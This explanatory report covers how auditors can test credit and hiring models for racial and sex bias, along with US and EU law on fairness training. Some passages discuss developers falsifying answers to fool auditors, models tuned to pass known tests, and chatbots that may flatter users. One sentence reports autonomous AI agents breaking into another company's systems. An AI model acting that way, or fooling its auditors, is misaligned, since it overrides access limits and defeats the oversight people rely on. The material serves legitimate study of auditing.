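An auditor who sees only a "yes" can't tell whose application produced it. To know that the answer is wrong for this applicant, the auditor would already have to know how the model treats such people. The auditor can learn more from the values in the first hidden layer, because that layer works directly on the inputs. If one of those values normally rises with income, for example, a high value for a poor applicant suggests that the developer used somebody else's record.

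How much access an auditor needs also depends on how carefully the developer lies. In an easier version of the experiment, the substitute was the closest person with the opposite decision. These substitutes tended to be near the cutoff, so their scores were close to zero, and an auditor who saw the scores could detect the false answers almost perfectly. In the main experiment, the developer handed over the substitute's real activations. A more careful developer could invent activations that fit the queried person. An auditor with the weights could check the answer by running that person's data through the model, provided these were the weights actually in use.

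The ability to detect deception may not carry over to new kinds either. In a third task, Goyal and colleagues trained auditing networks to detect lies generated by large language models. With full access and the most data, the average AUC was 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training and 0.67 on other kinds.

These results qualify Cen and Alur's argument that black-box audits are guaranteed to be faithful to how a system would behave in practice. The guarantee holds if the auditor is querying the real model, but not if the developer can alter the answers before the auditor sees them. In the later study, which Cen co-wrote, auditors who saw only decisions couldn't detect the switch.

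### Auditing with pairs of people

An auditor can sometimes estimate the gap between groups without knowing which answers are false. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) propose a black-box method for doing this. For each bias probe, the auditor submits data for one person from each group and learns only the difference between the model's decisions for them, so the probe doesn't read the model's internals, despite its name.

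In the loan table, the auditor could pair A with F, B with G, C with H, D with I and E with J. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the differences are 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0. Their average is 0.4, the gap of 40 percentage points. Any other way of pairing the five men with the five women gives the same average. An auditor who sees a difference of 0 can't tell whether the lender approved both people or refused both, so the developer discloses less about its model than it would by answering for each person separately.

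To save queries, the auditor starts with a collection of rules that the model might follow. If all the remaining rules predict the same difference for a pair, the auditor skips it. Otherwise, the auditor queries the model and discards every rule that predicted a different answer. Ajarra and Basu tested this method on data about reoffending, credit and students. After 1,000 queries, this method's error was generally much smaller than that of directly comparing approval rates or of reconstructing the model first. Reconstruction could be more accurate when it identified the exact model, but many developers want to prevent that.

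A second version of the method is designed for developers who falsify answers. The auditor asks about several similar pairs and uses the most common response. In five runs on a linear model of reoffending, a 40% chance of an attack on each response raised this version's error in the estimated gap from 0.019 to 0.021. It raised the reconstruction method's error from 0 to 0.074.

This is compatible with the finding that decisions alone don't expose false answers. The auditors in Goyal and colleagues' experiment had to judge each response separately, for models they had never seen. Ajarra and Basu's auditor can outvote a false response without identifying it, but their guarantee assumes that similar pairs usually have the same honest answer and that the chance of a false response is always below one half. A developer that reports an approval for every refused woman with a certain background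 would violate the second assumption, and the vote would return the false answer. To detect this, the auditor would have to compare the reported answers with decisions that real applicants received.

The method can also show where a gap is largest. On the reoffending data, the gap was larger among non-white people with several previous arrests. Ajarra and Basu warn against reading these patterns as causal effects of the features, so the patterns don't measure the influence of Z either.

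### When nobody recorded race

All these simulated auditors know which group each person belongs to. US lenders may not collect race for most loans other than mortgages (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*), so real auditors often estimate it from surnames and addresses. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used such estimates in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

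The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on neighborhoods and surnames. Suppose a neighborhood is 30% Black and 70% white, and a surname is twice as common among Black people as among white people. The odds of 30 to 70 become 60 to 70, so a resident with that surname has a 46% chance of being Black. The calculation assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group.

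An auditor can use these probabilities to assign each person to the more likely group, sometimes leaving out people whose probability is below a threshold. Alternatively, the auditor can split each person between the groups, so that someone with a 46% chance of being Black counts as 0.46 of a Black applicant. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2019) shows that both methods can misestimate the gap between groups.

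Chen and colleagues' examples have two neighborhoods with 100 applicants each. The richer one has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. The auditor knows only the address. The first two lending policies in this table are theirs, and the third is added for comparison. Gaps are in percentage points.

| Approval in richer area, white / Black | Approval in poorer area, white / Black | True gap | Estimate from assigning | Estimate from splitting |
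|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| 80% / 60% | 40% / 20% | 36 | 48 | 19 |

Assigning everyone in the richer area to the white group makes a difference between neighborhoods look like a difference between races. Splitting avoids that mistake, but it treats neighbors of different races as if they had the same chance of approval. In the third row, the lender favors white applicants over their Black neighbors, so splitting hides nearly half of the gap.

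Chen and colleagues also checked both methods on about 17 million US mortgage applications in which applicants had reported their race. When race was inferred from address alone, assigning overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, while splitting understated them. Raising the threshold for assigning someone to a group from 50% to 90% increased both the overstatement and the share of people left out, which rose from 6.5% to 63%.

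The error doesn't always go in the same direction. In *Observing Context Improves Disparity Estimation when Race is Unobserved*, Kwegyir-Aggrey, Durvasula and colleagues (2024) cite research in which assigning people to groups understated gaps. They add a smaller set of local records that contain both race and the outcome, such as the loan decision. This clearly improved the estimates in tests on home loan and voter data, but someone must first collect the local records.

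Without such records, the data usually fit a range of gaps, and Kallus and colleagues argue that an auditor should report that range. In the third row of the table, an auditor without race labels sees approval rates of 74% in the richer area and 26% in the poorer one. If as many of the approvals as possible went to white applicants, the gap would be 92 points. If as many as possible went to Black applicants, the gap would be 12 points in their favor, so the auditor can't tell which group does better. In the first row, everyone in an area gets the same decision, so the only possible gap is 40 points.

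That first case has a counterpart in real audits of group-blind models. These models give identical decisions to people with identical inputs, so if the auditor's estimate of race uses every input the model uses, splitting gives the right gap in a large enough sample. But the estimated probabilities must be accurate, and to check them the auditor needs people whose race and full application are known.

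When an auditor has only surnames and addresses, fairness training could add a new error to the audit. A group-blind model trained with a penalty may pick up other clues to race and favor applicants who are likely Black over their white neighbors, as in the second row. Splitting would then overstate the remaining gap. If the model's other features favor white applicants more strongly, splitting would understate it.

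### How much access to ask for

New York's hiring rules, which bar the use of inferred race, let auditors use test data, including synthetic applicants, when there are too few historical records for a statistically significant result. Cen and Alur note that the rules don't specify how to construct the test data or what counts as significant. Auditors must be able to query the system to test it with synthetic applicants, which is one reason Cen and Alur treat black-box access as the minimum. They add that this access exposes no code or training data, works before release, and lets the auditor repeat the same test after the developer changes the model's design.

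They suggest deciding on further access by treating an audit as a hypothesis test, with the starting assumption serving as a legal presumption. Suppose an auditor queries a model about 100 people and finds a gap of 15 percentage points. With a standard error of 10 points, the true gap could plausibly be between about −5 and 35 points. If the law presumes equal treatment, the auditor hasn't disproved it. If the developer must instead show that the gap is below 20 points, the developer hasn't done so either. If the auditor found the same gap with 10,000 people, the range would shrink to between 13 and 17 points, without any access to the model's internals.

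Casper and colleagues focus more on what queries can't reveal. They warn that developers who know the tests can adjust a model's answers on the test cases without fixing its flawed reasoning. They also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a behavior is absent. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If no classifier could predict from the chatbot's internal representations whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against such flattery than a set of acceptable answers.

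The same reasoning applies to race or sex. If a representation contained no information about Z, the decisions computed from it couldn't depend on Z. But one failed probe can't establish that the information is absent, as the experiments on tweets showed.

Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that the access an auditor needs depends on the task. To measure an honest developer's outcome gap, an auditor might reasonably accept less access to the model's internals in return for more queries. But seeing only the decisions was not enough to detect false answers, however many queries the auditor made. Outsiders may not get even the minimum access that Cen and Alur propose. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate. They had to keep to seven agreed questions and could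 not query the main model involved.

Companies resist deeper access partly because they fear leaks. Casper and colleagues describe ways to reduce that risk, such as having auditors work at the developer's site or letting them run tests remotely without copying the weights. In one proposal, auditors write their tests using a mock model and mock data, and the developer runs those tests on the real ones. An auditor could submit a training run with λ = 0 this way and receive only the resulting decisions, but would still have to verify that the developer had used the real records.

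## US credit models and the law on disparate treatment

Upstart, an online platform that uses machine learning to price consumer loans, has opened its working credit model to outsiders more fully than most companies. Under a December 2020 agreement, the law firm Relman Colfax examined the model as an independent monitor until March 2024. The monitor could train new models on Upstart's own loan records, so it had the comparison models that most auditors lack. It still couldn't rule out that Upstart's model combined harmless-looking features into a proxy for race. It also didn't validate the adversarial debiasing that Upstart adopted before the monitorship ended.

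### What counts as a less discriminatory alternative

A lender can cause an unlawful disparate impact with a model that applies the same rule to everyone. The monitor's third report, Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2022), sets out the test in three steps:

1. Does the model disproportionately harm a protected group?
2. Does it serve a legitimate business need, such as predicting default?
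3. Could another model serve that need with less harm?

Lenders call the model in the third step a less discriminatory alternative. They can look for one by adding a fairness penalty or an adversary to the training. In the older, simpler methods, a developer trains many ordinary models, each with different features left out or different hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of a decision tree. The developer then compares the models' accuracy and their gaps between groups.

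The simpler search also lets race influence the weights, because someone uses race, or an estimate of it, to choose which set of weights the lender will use. The training loss doesn't include race, so an auditor who read only the chosen model's training code would not see that race was used.

### What the monitor tested at Upstart

The dispute began with Upstart's use of education data. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended a historically Black or Hispanic-serving college. Upstart disputed the finding but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to appoint a monitor.

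Before the tests began, Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and grouped them by graduates' incomes instead. It also adjusted those incomes for schools where at least 80% of students belong to one racial group. Suppose graduates earn an average of $50,000 at these schools and $60,000 at other schools. If graduates of one of these schools earn $55,000, which is 10% above the average for such schools, the model treats it like one of the other schools whose graduates earn $66,000. The applicant's race is not an input, but the adjusted income figure is, and it depends partly on the racial makeup of the applicant's college.

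The monitor measured approval gaps with the impact ratio and investigated further if a group's ratio was below 0.90. Black applicants' ratio was below that level in 2021 and early 2022. The exact figure is withheld from the public reports.

The monitor also tested separately for proxies. US credit law generally forbids a lender to use race as a variable, and the ban extends to a "close proxy", which the monitor defines as a variable that predicts the outcome solely or largely because it correlates with a protected attribute. The irrelevant feature in the two-weight hiring example would probably qualify, since its whole weight came from its correlation with sex. At Upstart, the monitor found no evidence that any single input was a close proxy for race, national origin, sex or age. Some inputs predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but the monitor found no evidence that they helped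 the model mainly for this reason.

The test covered inputs one at a time. Relman Colfax's final report as monitor, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), explains that a machine-learning model can combine its inputs into temporary internal variables, which might predict race even if no single input does. The monitor's method could not detect such variables, but a probe of the model's intermediate values could have tested for them.

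### Two alternative models

The monitor searched for a less discriminatory alternative by trying combinations of features and settings, without a fairness penalty or adversary. Most candidates were too inaccurate or didn't narrow the gaps, and the third report focuses on two that did better. Both appear here under the monitor's names, compared with Upstart's existing model. Error is in points on a confidential scale that covers both default and early repayment.

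| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in error | 4.8 points | 15.3 points |
| Change in accepted loan offers | +3.7% | +10.5% |
| Change in expected profit for lenders and investors | −3.6% | −12.2% |

Both models would have raised approval rates for Black applicants. Model 4 would have brought every tested group's impact ratio to at least 0.90. The profit figures assume that the existing model predicts every borrower's behavior correctly, an assumption Relman Colfax knew to be false.

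The monitor accepted an alternative if its error was within 10 points of the existing model's. Ten points was the standard error of the existing model's average error, calculated from five rounds of training and testing on different parts of the data. Model 2 passed and Model 4 failed. Model 2 also predicted default alone about as well as the existing model did, so its extra error seems to have come mainly from predicting early repayment. Early repayment matters to investors, but it is a weaker reason than default to refuse somebody a loan.

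Upstart had updated its model by the time the monitor finished, so the monitor did not recommend adopting Model 2 but asked Upstart to apply the same search to future versions.

### Why the parties couldn't agree on accuracy

Upstart accepted nearly all of the monitor's other recommendations but rejected the 10-point margin. The disagreement is easiest to see with invented error figures for five test rounds:

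| Round | Existing model | Alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 104 | 4 |
| 2 | 110 | 115 | 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 94 | 4 |
| 4 | 120 | 125 | 5 |
| 5 | 80 | 84 | 4 |
| Average | 100 | 104.4 | 4.4 |

Upstart compares the two models round by round. The alternative is worse every time by almost the same amount, so the loss of accuracy is almost certainly real. The monitor looks at how much the existing model's results vary. The standard error of that model's average is about 7 points, so 104.4 is within the range Upstart already accepts when it deploys a model.

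Upstart's comparison is the better way to find out whether one model is less accurate than another. The monitor asked whether the difference would matter in practice, which is closer to the legal question. But the monitor's margin is an awkward measure of this, because it shrinks as the number of test rounds grows. With the 15 rounds Upstart uses, the monitor calculated a margin of about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just have passed. Some lenders instead decide in advance how much accuracy they are willing to lose, for example 5% on a standard measure.

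The monitor also tested an alternative model on later loans. The alternative's error was 8.9 points higher than a baseline model's on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points higher on loans from early 2019. This supports the view that small differences in development can disappear in use. However, the monitor had used records up to 2021 to choose which features to drop, so information from the test period had leaked into the alternative model.

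Relman Colfax conceded that a court might side with Upstart. It also warned that under Upstart's standard, lenders would rarely if ever adopt an alternative, because developers have already tuned the existing model to do as well as possible on the chosen measure. A company could then run an elaborate search before every update without ever adopting an alternative.

### Adversarial debiasing at Upstart and Zest AI

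Upstart told the monitor that it had developed a better search method based on adversarial debiasing. The parties were already at an impasse and the monitorship was ending, so the monitor did not validate the method. Upstart planned to use it mainly when a group's impact ratio fell below 0.80, because of operational costs. The monitor wanted a threshold of 0.90.

Upstart's *The Power of Adversarial Debiasing* describes the method's two stages. Upstart first trains a main model for accuracy alone and freezes its predictions. It then trains a second model, the adjuster, to change those predictions as little as possible while preventing an adversary from detecting a protected attribute. The company reports that removing variables reduced accuracy without much gain in fairness, and that tuning the settings was slow and helped only slightly. The monitor had combined variable removal and tuning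 to find Model 2.

Upstart's design has a real advantage for auditors, because the company already has the comparison model. If the main model predicts an 8% risk of default and the final figure is 7%, the adjuster has lowered the risk by one point. An auditor with both figures for many applicants, plus estimates of their race, could check whether the adjustments follow race. (An attacker with both figures could try to infer an applicant's race in the same way.)

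But the comparison would cover only the last correction. Any adjustment for the racial makeup of colleges would already be inside the main model, even though Upstart trains that model "solely for accuracy". Upstart also writes that predictions are assumed to be unbiased if the adversary can't detect a protected attribute. The experiments on tweets and photos showed that this assumption is weak when only one adversary has been tested.

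Zest AI sells a similar method to banks and other lenders. Its article *Automating the search for the fairest model* describes a credit model paired with a companion model that estimates each borrower's race. When approvals correlate strongly with race, the companion model returns small adjustments to make across the credit model's variables. In one auto lender's model, approvals of African-American applicants rose by 4% while performance dropped by 0.2%, which cut profit by about two dollars per loan. At a bank offering personal loans, approvals of borrowers of color rose by 6% for a 0.1% drop in performance. Both examples are the seller's own, and the article doesn't describe the data behind them.

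Zest AI says that its technique doesn't introduce protected-class data to train the model, but this is true only of the credit model's inputs. Zest's patent, *Systems and methods for model fairness* (2024), describes an adversary that learns from the credit model's score and each person's known protected attribute. The training objective then combines the credit model's original goal with the adversary's error rate, so the protected attributes affect the credit model's weights.

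The patent also describes varying the weight of the adversary's error to make a series of models, from which a user chooses one. Its software can write reports that compare the original model with the fairer one in accuracy, fairness and the importance of each input. A lender that kept such a report would have much of the evidence an auditor needs, but in a lawsuit the report could also show that the lender changed its model because of race.

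### Is group-blind training disparate treatment?

Zest AI argues, as developers usually do, that its credit model can't treat applicants differently because of race, since the model doesn't receive race as an input. Whether lawyers agree depends partly on the type of decision, because different statutes cover credit, housing and employment.

| Statute | What it covers | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact in late 2026 |
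|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act | All kinds of credit | Forbidden, with limited exceptions | The federal regulator says the Act doesn't cover it |
| Fair Housing Act | Housing, including home loans | Forbidden | The Supreme Court recognized such claims in 2015 |
| Title VII of the Civil Rights Act | Employment | Forbidden, with an explicit ban on different cutoff scores by group | Written into the statute |

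Lohaus and colleagues base their legal argument on the ban in the last row, which Congress added in 1991. It forbids employers to use different cutoffs on employment tests by race or sex, even to help a disadvantaged group. They argue in three steps that some group-blind networks also apply different cutoffs to different groups.

First, a decision maker who infers someone's race can discriminate as much as one who reads it on a form. They cite *Hunt v. Cromartie*, a 1999 Supreme Court case in which the plaintiffs argued that location had served as a proxy for race. Second, their merged network treats people differently because it adds or subtracts points according to inferred sex. Third, courts accept indirect evidence that people who were "similarly situated" to the plaintiff, except for a trait such as race or sex, systematically received better treatment. If a fairness-trained network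 makes nearly the same decisions as the merged network, the same evidence should count against it, regardless of its weights.

A lender or employer could challenge the third step by disputing who is similarly situated. Lohaus and colleagues compare people who get the same score from a network trained without a fairness penalty. If that network learned from biased decisions, equal scores don't show that two people are equally qualified. In the loan-rate example, the biased clerks' formula gives a White and a non-White applicant the same rate only if the non-White applicant earns more. Lohaus and colleagues accept this defense, but only in narrow circumstances. The defense would be harder to use in lending, where the training labels usually record who repaid, although nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

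They also summarize how legal scholars disagree:

- Joshua Kroll and his co-authors consider fairness methods in the initial design safer than changing people's scores afterwards. Lohaus and colleagues reply that this view relies on not knowing how the finished model behaves.
- Deborah Hellman argues that disparate treatment depends on intent, so even using a protected attribute at decision time can sometimes be lawful.
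- Jason Bent argues that combining racial data with any fairness constraint shows an intent to treat races differently, even if the developer uses the data only in training. He would also count any person whose decision changes when the constraint is added as evidence.

Random variation complicates Bent's second argument, since retraining a network changes some decisions even without a new constraint. Lohaus and colleagues therefore look for a systematic change in decisions across a population. They also reject his view that every fairness constraint is suspect, since a constraint that makes a model equally accurate for all groups may not disadvantage anyone because of race.

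Pauline Kim, a law professor, argues in her article on race-aware algorithms that knowing about race while designing a model isn't the same as treating a person worse because of race. A developer who discovers that a feature is misleading for Black applicants and replaces it has used racial data to fix a mistake. In her view, nobody has a right to the decision the faulty version would have produced, and there was never a single "original" model to serve as the standard.

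Kim's argument fits the monitor's search at Upstart well. The monitor would have used race to choose between two models, each trained in the ordinary way to predict repayment. The argument is less convincing for the fairest "attractive" classifiers, where swapping the inferred sex changed up to about 30% of answers and always favored the same group. If a hiring model showed this pattern, a court would have good reason to ask how it differed from separate cutoffs for each group.

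The face experiments don't transfer directly to credit. In them, 94% of the group head's outputs were within 0.1 of 0 or 1. A loan application rarely reveals race that clearly, and lenders who stop at an impact ratio of 0.80 or 0.90 need a weaker correction than full parity would require. Lohaus and colleagues also limit their legal analysis to education, employment and housing. The more relevant question in credit is whether some combination of features inside the model is a close proxy for race, and the monitor at Upstart had no way to test that.

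### The rules on credit in late 2026

Until recently, federal regulators encouraged lenders to look for less discriminatory models. Yolanda McGill of Zest AI writes in *CFPB should support the use of AI to reduce lending discrimination* that the head of fair lending at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) said in March 2023 that lenders had a duty to keep checking for them. Documenting the search was still risky, and McGill asked regulators to state that acknowledging a better model isn't, by itself, evidence of past wrongdoing.

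Federal policy has since reversed. Executive Order 14281, issued in April 2025, directed agencies to deprioritize disparate-impact enforcement. The CFPB then amended Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in a final rule effective July 21, 2026. The old regulation allowed for an "effects test", and under its official commentary a practice could be illegal if a lender could reasonably achieve the same business need with less disparate impact. The new rule removes the test. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* notes that this is the first time in nearly 50 years that the regulator has denied that the Act authorizes disparate-impact liability. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

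For personal loans like those in the Upstart monitorship, the rule removes the main federal reason to search for an alternative, but the ban on disparate treatment remains. Training against an adversary therefore gives a lender less legal protection than before and carries the same legal risk, and a detailed record of the training could help someone suing over it. A cautious lender might stop searching, or use only the simpler methods and keep fewer records. Either response would make an outside audit harder.

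The rule also restricts special purpose credit programs, which let lenders openly offer better terms to disadvantaged groups, sometimes defined by race or sex. During the monitorship, Upstart had proposed a program that would have offered lower rates based on the applicant's census tract, but the monitor and the advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* says the new rule practically eliminates such programs at for-profit lenders. PYMNTS's *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the bureau also withdrew its guidance on how to set them up. A lender that still wants to narrow a racial gap now has more reason to do it inside a group-blind model, where the correction is harder to see.

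Courts may not accept the bureau's reading of the Act. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued on October 29, 2026, to overturn the changes, according to their lawyers' release, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, Law360 reported in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. If a court restores the effects test, a lender that stopped searching for better models in 2026 may struggle to show that none was available, so lenders have a reason to keep the original model and the results of any search. Mortgage lenders have a stronger reason, because the CFPB's rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act.

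State law can have the opposite effect. New Jersey adopted a disparate-impact rule in December 2025 that covers home lending, and state officials have said that its provisions on automated decision tools apply to lenders. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block the rule in September 2026. The association claims that the rule makes a home lender prove that no less discriminatory option existed (Romero 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). If the association is right, a New Jersey mortgage lender needs to search thoroughly for less discriminatory options and document the search well.

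The association also argues that the rule pushes lenders to consider race, because doing so would best protect them against claims, even though federal law forbids it. How far federal law allows fairness training depends on how the dispute about group-blind models is resolved. If Kim is right, a lender can use race to choose or repair a model without treating any applicant differently because of race. But if Bent is right, the records that would protect the lender under New Jersey's rule could be evidence against it under federal law. No judge had ruled on the association's claims when Romero reported the suit.

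## EU rules on using and deleting sensitive data

The law on fairness training is clearer in the European Union than in the United States. EU law explicitly permits some developers to use data on race or ethnicity to correct bias in an AI system, but they must delete the data once they have corrected the bias. A later auditor may need that data, and although regulators can demand a developer's datasets, they cannot obtain data the developer has lawfully deleted.

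Two laws set these rules. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers all kinds of personal data. The main requirements of the AI Act of 2024 apply to AI systems with "high-risk" uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

### Why ethnicity data needs special permission

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Age and gender are not on the list, as *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) points out. A developer who trains a model to close a gap between men and women therefore needs no Article 9 exception to use gender data, but the GDPR's other rules still apply, including its limit on how long developers can keep personal data.

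One exception is explicit consent, but consent is often invalid when the person requesting it has power over the person giving it, as an employer has over a job applicant. Another exception covers a "substantial public interest", but only if EU or national law provides for it and sets safeguards. Van Bekkum (2024), in *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems*, knew of no national law that did this for correcting bias in AI, but Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act does.

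Article 10(5) never took effect. It was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but six days earlier the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, deleted it and moved its contents to a new Article 4a. The conditions are essentially the same, so most of what lawyers wrote about Article 10(5) also applies to Article 4a.

### Six conditions

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops it, may use special categories of data as far as "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. It must also meet six conditions:

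| Point | Condition | Consequence for an auditor |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Other data, such as synthetic or anonymised data, would not work | The provider must have a reason for using real records |
| (b) | Security measures and technical limits on re-use | The provider can't freely use the data for a new purpose |
| (c) | Strict, documented control of access | A log shows who used the data |
| (d) | No transfer to other parties, and no access by them | An outside auditor apparently can't see the data |
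| (e) | Deletion once the provider has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | The data may be gone before the audit |
| (f) | A record of why the data was strictly necessary | The auditor learns the reasons, but not necessarily the results |

The exception does not clearly cover fairness penalties. It refers to the provider's duty under Article 10(2) to examine its datasets for bias and reduce what it finds. *It's complicated* (2025) reads this as a duty about input data, and notes that the Act separately addresses biased outputs from systems that keep learning after release. Van Bekkum concludes that providers cannot use the exception to look for biases encoded in the model. A fairness penalty uses ethnicity to alter the model and leaves the data unchanged, but it probably qualifies if the provider found the bias in the training data and uses the penalty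 to correct it. Testing the model for bias years later is harder to justify under the same wording.

*On Algorithmic Fairness and the EU Regulations* (2024) examines a recruitment case and finds that correcting bias with ethnicity data can be lawful if the provider meets all the conditions. Later using the same data for another purpose would violate both laws.

The Act doesn't define "bias" or specify when a provider has corrected it. A provider could argue that the correction is incomplete until it has checked the model on real applicants. But van Bekkum points out that longer storage raises the risk of a data breach, which weighs against keeping the data under the strict-necessity test. Setting a long retention period doesn't help either, because the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias, even if the period hasn't ended.

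*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes a compliance checklist that covers whether the provider has a written deletion procedure, a person responsible for it and a verifiable log of each deletion. A provider that follows the checklist can prove when it deleted the data, but an auditor can't learn from the log what the data showed.

### A hiring model audited two years later

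Suppose a provider trains a hiring model in 2028 on 20,000 past applications, with the ethnicity of every applicant. It uses a fairness penalty with λ = 2. Before deleting the ethnicity data, it tests the model on other applicants and compares it with a version trained without the penalty:

| Model | Majority selected | Minority selected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
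| λ = 2 | 27% | 24% | 3 points |

An auditor in 2030 can still query the model to measure its overall selection rate and see how its decisions respond to a proxy such as postcode. Measuring the current gap between ethnic groups requires a new group of applicants whose ethnicity is known. Article 4a now allows the employer using the model to collect this information, under the same six conditions. The employer would probably have to calculate the gap itself and give the auditor only the totals.

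It would also need many applicants, because even 400 in each group would be too few to reliably tell a true gap of 3 points from zero.

Without new ethnicity data, the auditor can look only for other kinds of unequal treatment. A Dutch agency used an algorithm to choose students for fraud checks, based on their age, type of education and distance from their parents' home. Auditors of the algorithm lacked ethnicity data, so they tested for bias against groups that discrimination law doesn't name. Van Bekkum thinks such a test can give a first impression, but that finding discrimination against a particular ethnic group still requires sensitive data.

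Nobody can recalculate the 2028 gaps. If the provider compared only two broad groups, the auditor can't find out how the model treated a smaller group within the minority.

An auditor can still partly measure the penalty's effect after the ethnicity data is deleted. Training with λ = 0 doesn't use ethnicity, so an auditor with the code and the remaining records can train comparison models from several random starts. But the auditor can't repeat the training with λ = 2, because computing the penalty requires each applicant's ethnicity, so the audit would have only one penalized model. The auditor could see whether that model differs from the unpenalized models more than they differ from each other, but not how much a second penalized model would have differed from the first.

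Even this depends on the provider having kept the applications. Article 4a requires deletion only of the special categories, but the GDPR's storage limit also covers CVs, and a company may have deleted rejected applicants' files within two years. A provider that plans for an audit should therefore save more than the finished model:

| Record | Use of individual ethnicity data | What it adds in 2030 |
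|---|---|---|
| A λ = 0 model trained on the same applications | None | Decisions on new applicants with and without the penalty |
| Several λ = 2 models from different random starts | In training | The random variation between penalized models |
| The code, settings and every λ the provider tried | None | The strength of the penalty and how the provider chose it |
| Test results by group for each λ, with group sizes | Totals only | The gaps before and after, as the provider measured them |
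| Synthetic applications made before the deletion | To generate them | A rough repeat of the penalized training |

The saved λ = 0 model is the most useful of these. Its training never used the ethnicity column, so the deletion duty gives the provider little reason to destroy it. The provider should store it securely because of the inference attacks that combine both models.

Test results can also reveal decisions about individuals. If they include only two people from a small group and show that the model rejected both, anyone who knows who those people are learns what the model decided about them. The provider can merge small groups or leave them out. A penalized model trained on synthetic data may behave quite differently from the original if the data doesn't reproduce the real links between ethnicity and its proxies.

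The Act already requires some of these records. The technical documentation listed in Annex IV covers the main design choices, what the system optimizes for, and signed test reports, including measures of potentially discriminatory effects. It doesn't include a comparison model. Providers must keep this documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market.

An auditor also has to trust the provider's totals, since nobody can check them against the deleted data. To reduce this problem, the provider could run an outside auditor's test code before deleting the data, and release only the results.

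### What regulators can demand

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, the regulators that check whether products meet EU rules. For banks, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. The amended text on the European Commission's *Article 74* page gives these authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and to its training, validation and testing data, as far as their task requires. They can also obtain the source code if they give reasons, but only if they need it to assess whether the system complies with the Act and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient.

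In the hiring example, a regulator could obtain the surviving records and possibly the code, then use them to train comparison models with λ = 0. But Article 74 doesn't require the provider to keep the data. It doesn't mention model weights either, although it leaves the authorities' general powers over products in place.

Article 74 also seems to conflict with condition (d) of Article 4a. Until the ethnicity data is deleted, Article 74 entitles a regulator to full access to the training data, while condition (d) forbids "other parties" from accessing the ethnicity data. The regulator's right presumably prevails, since otherwise no authority could check the correction, but neither article refers to the other.

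The AI Office, the European Commission's own enforcement body, has stronger powers. It can order a company to retain data and documents, and can appoint independent auditors. A retention order issued early enough might preserve the ethnicity data, but the Act has no rule on how such an order relates to the duty to delete. The AI Office is responsible mainly for systems built on a general-purpose model from the same company or group, and for AI in very large online platforms and search engines. A hiring tool that a company builds on its own large language model could be covered, but the purpose-built model in the example would not be.

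Private auditors have no comparable rights. The Act follows EU product law, in which the manufacturer checks its own product and public authorities supervise it. Most hiring systems don't need outside certification, because among the high-risk uses that the Act lists by purpose, only biometric systems currently go through outside assessment bodies. A private auditor therefore depends on a contract with the provider, which can refuse to show trade secrets and can cite condition (d) to withhold the ethnicity data.

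Public bodies that enforce discrimination law can get documentation through the market surveillance authority, and they keep any powers they have under other laws. An advocacy group that suspects discrimination can complain to the authority but can't inspect the datasets itself.

### When model weights count as personal data

Deleting the ethnicity column leaves the weights unchanged. If the weights reveal the ethnicity of people in the training data, the provider may still hold data about them. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, considered when a trained model holds personal data.

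The Board concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about individuals may remain "absorbed" in its parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if the risk is insignificant, for every person in the training data, that somebody could extract their personal data directly from the model or obtain it through queries, intentionally or not.

Regulators have to consider every means that the company or an outsider is reasonably likely to use, taking into account the cost, the time and any extra information the attacker may have. A model that anyone can download may therefore need stronger protection than one that only employees can access. The Board recommends testing against known attacks, including attribute inference, but warns that passing such a test shows resistance only to those attacks. The same limit applied to the tests that used attackers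 trained on tweets.

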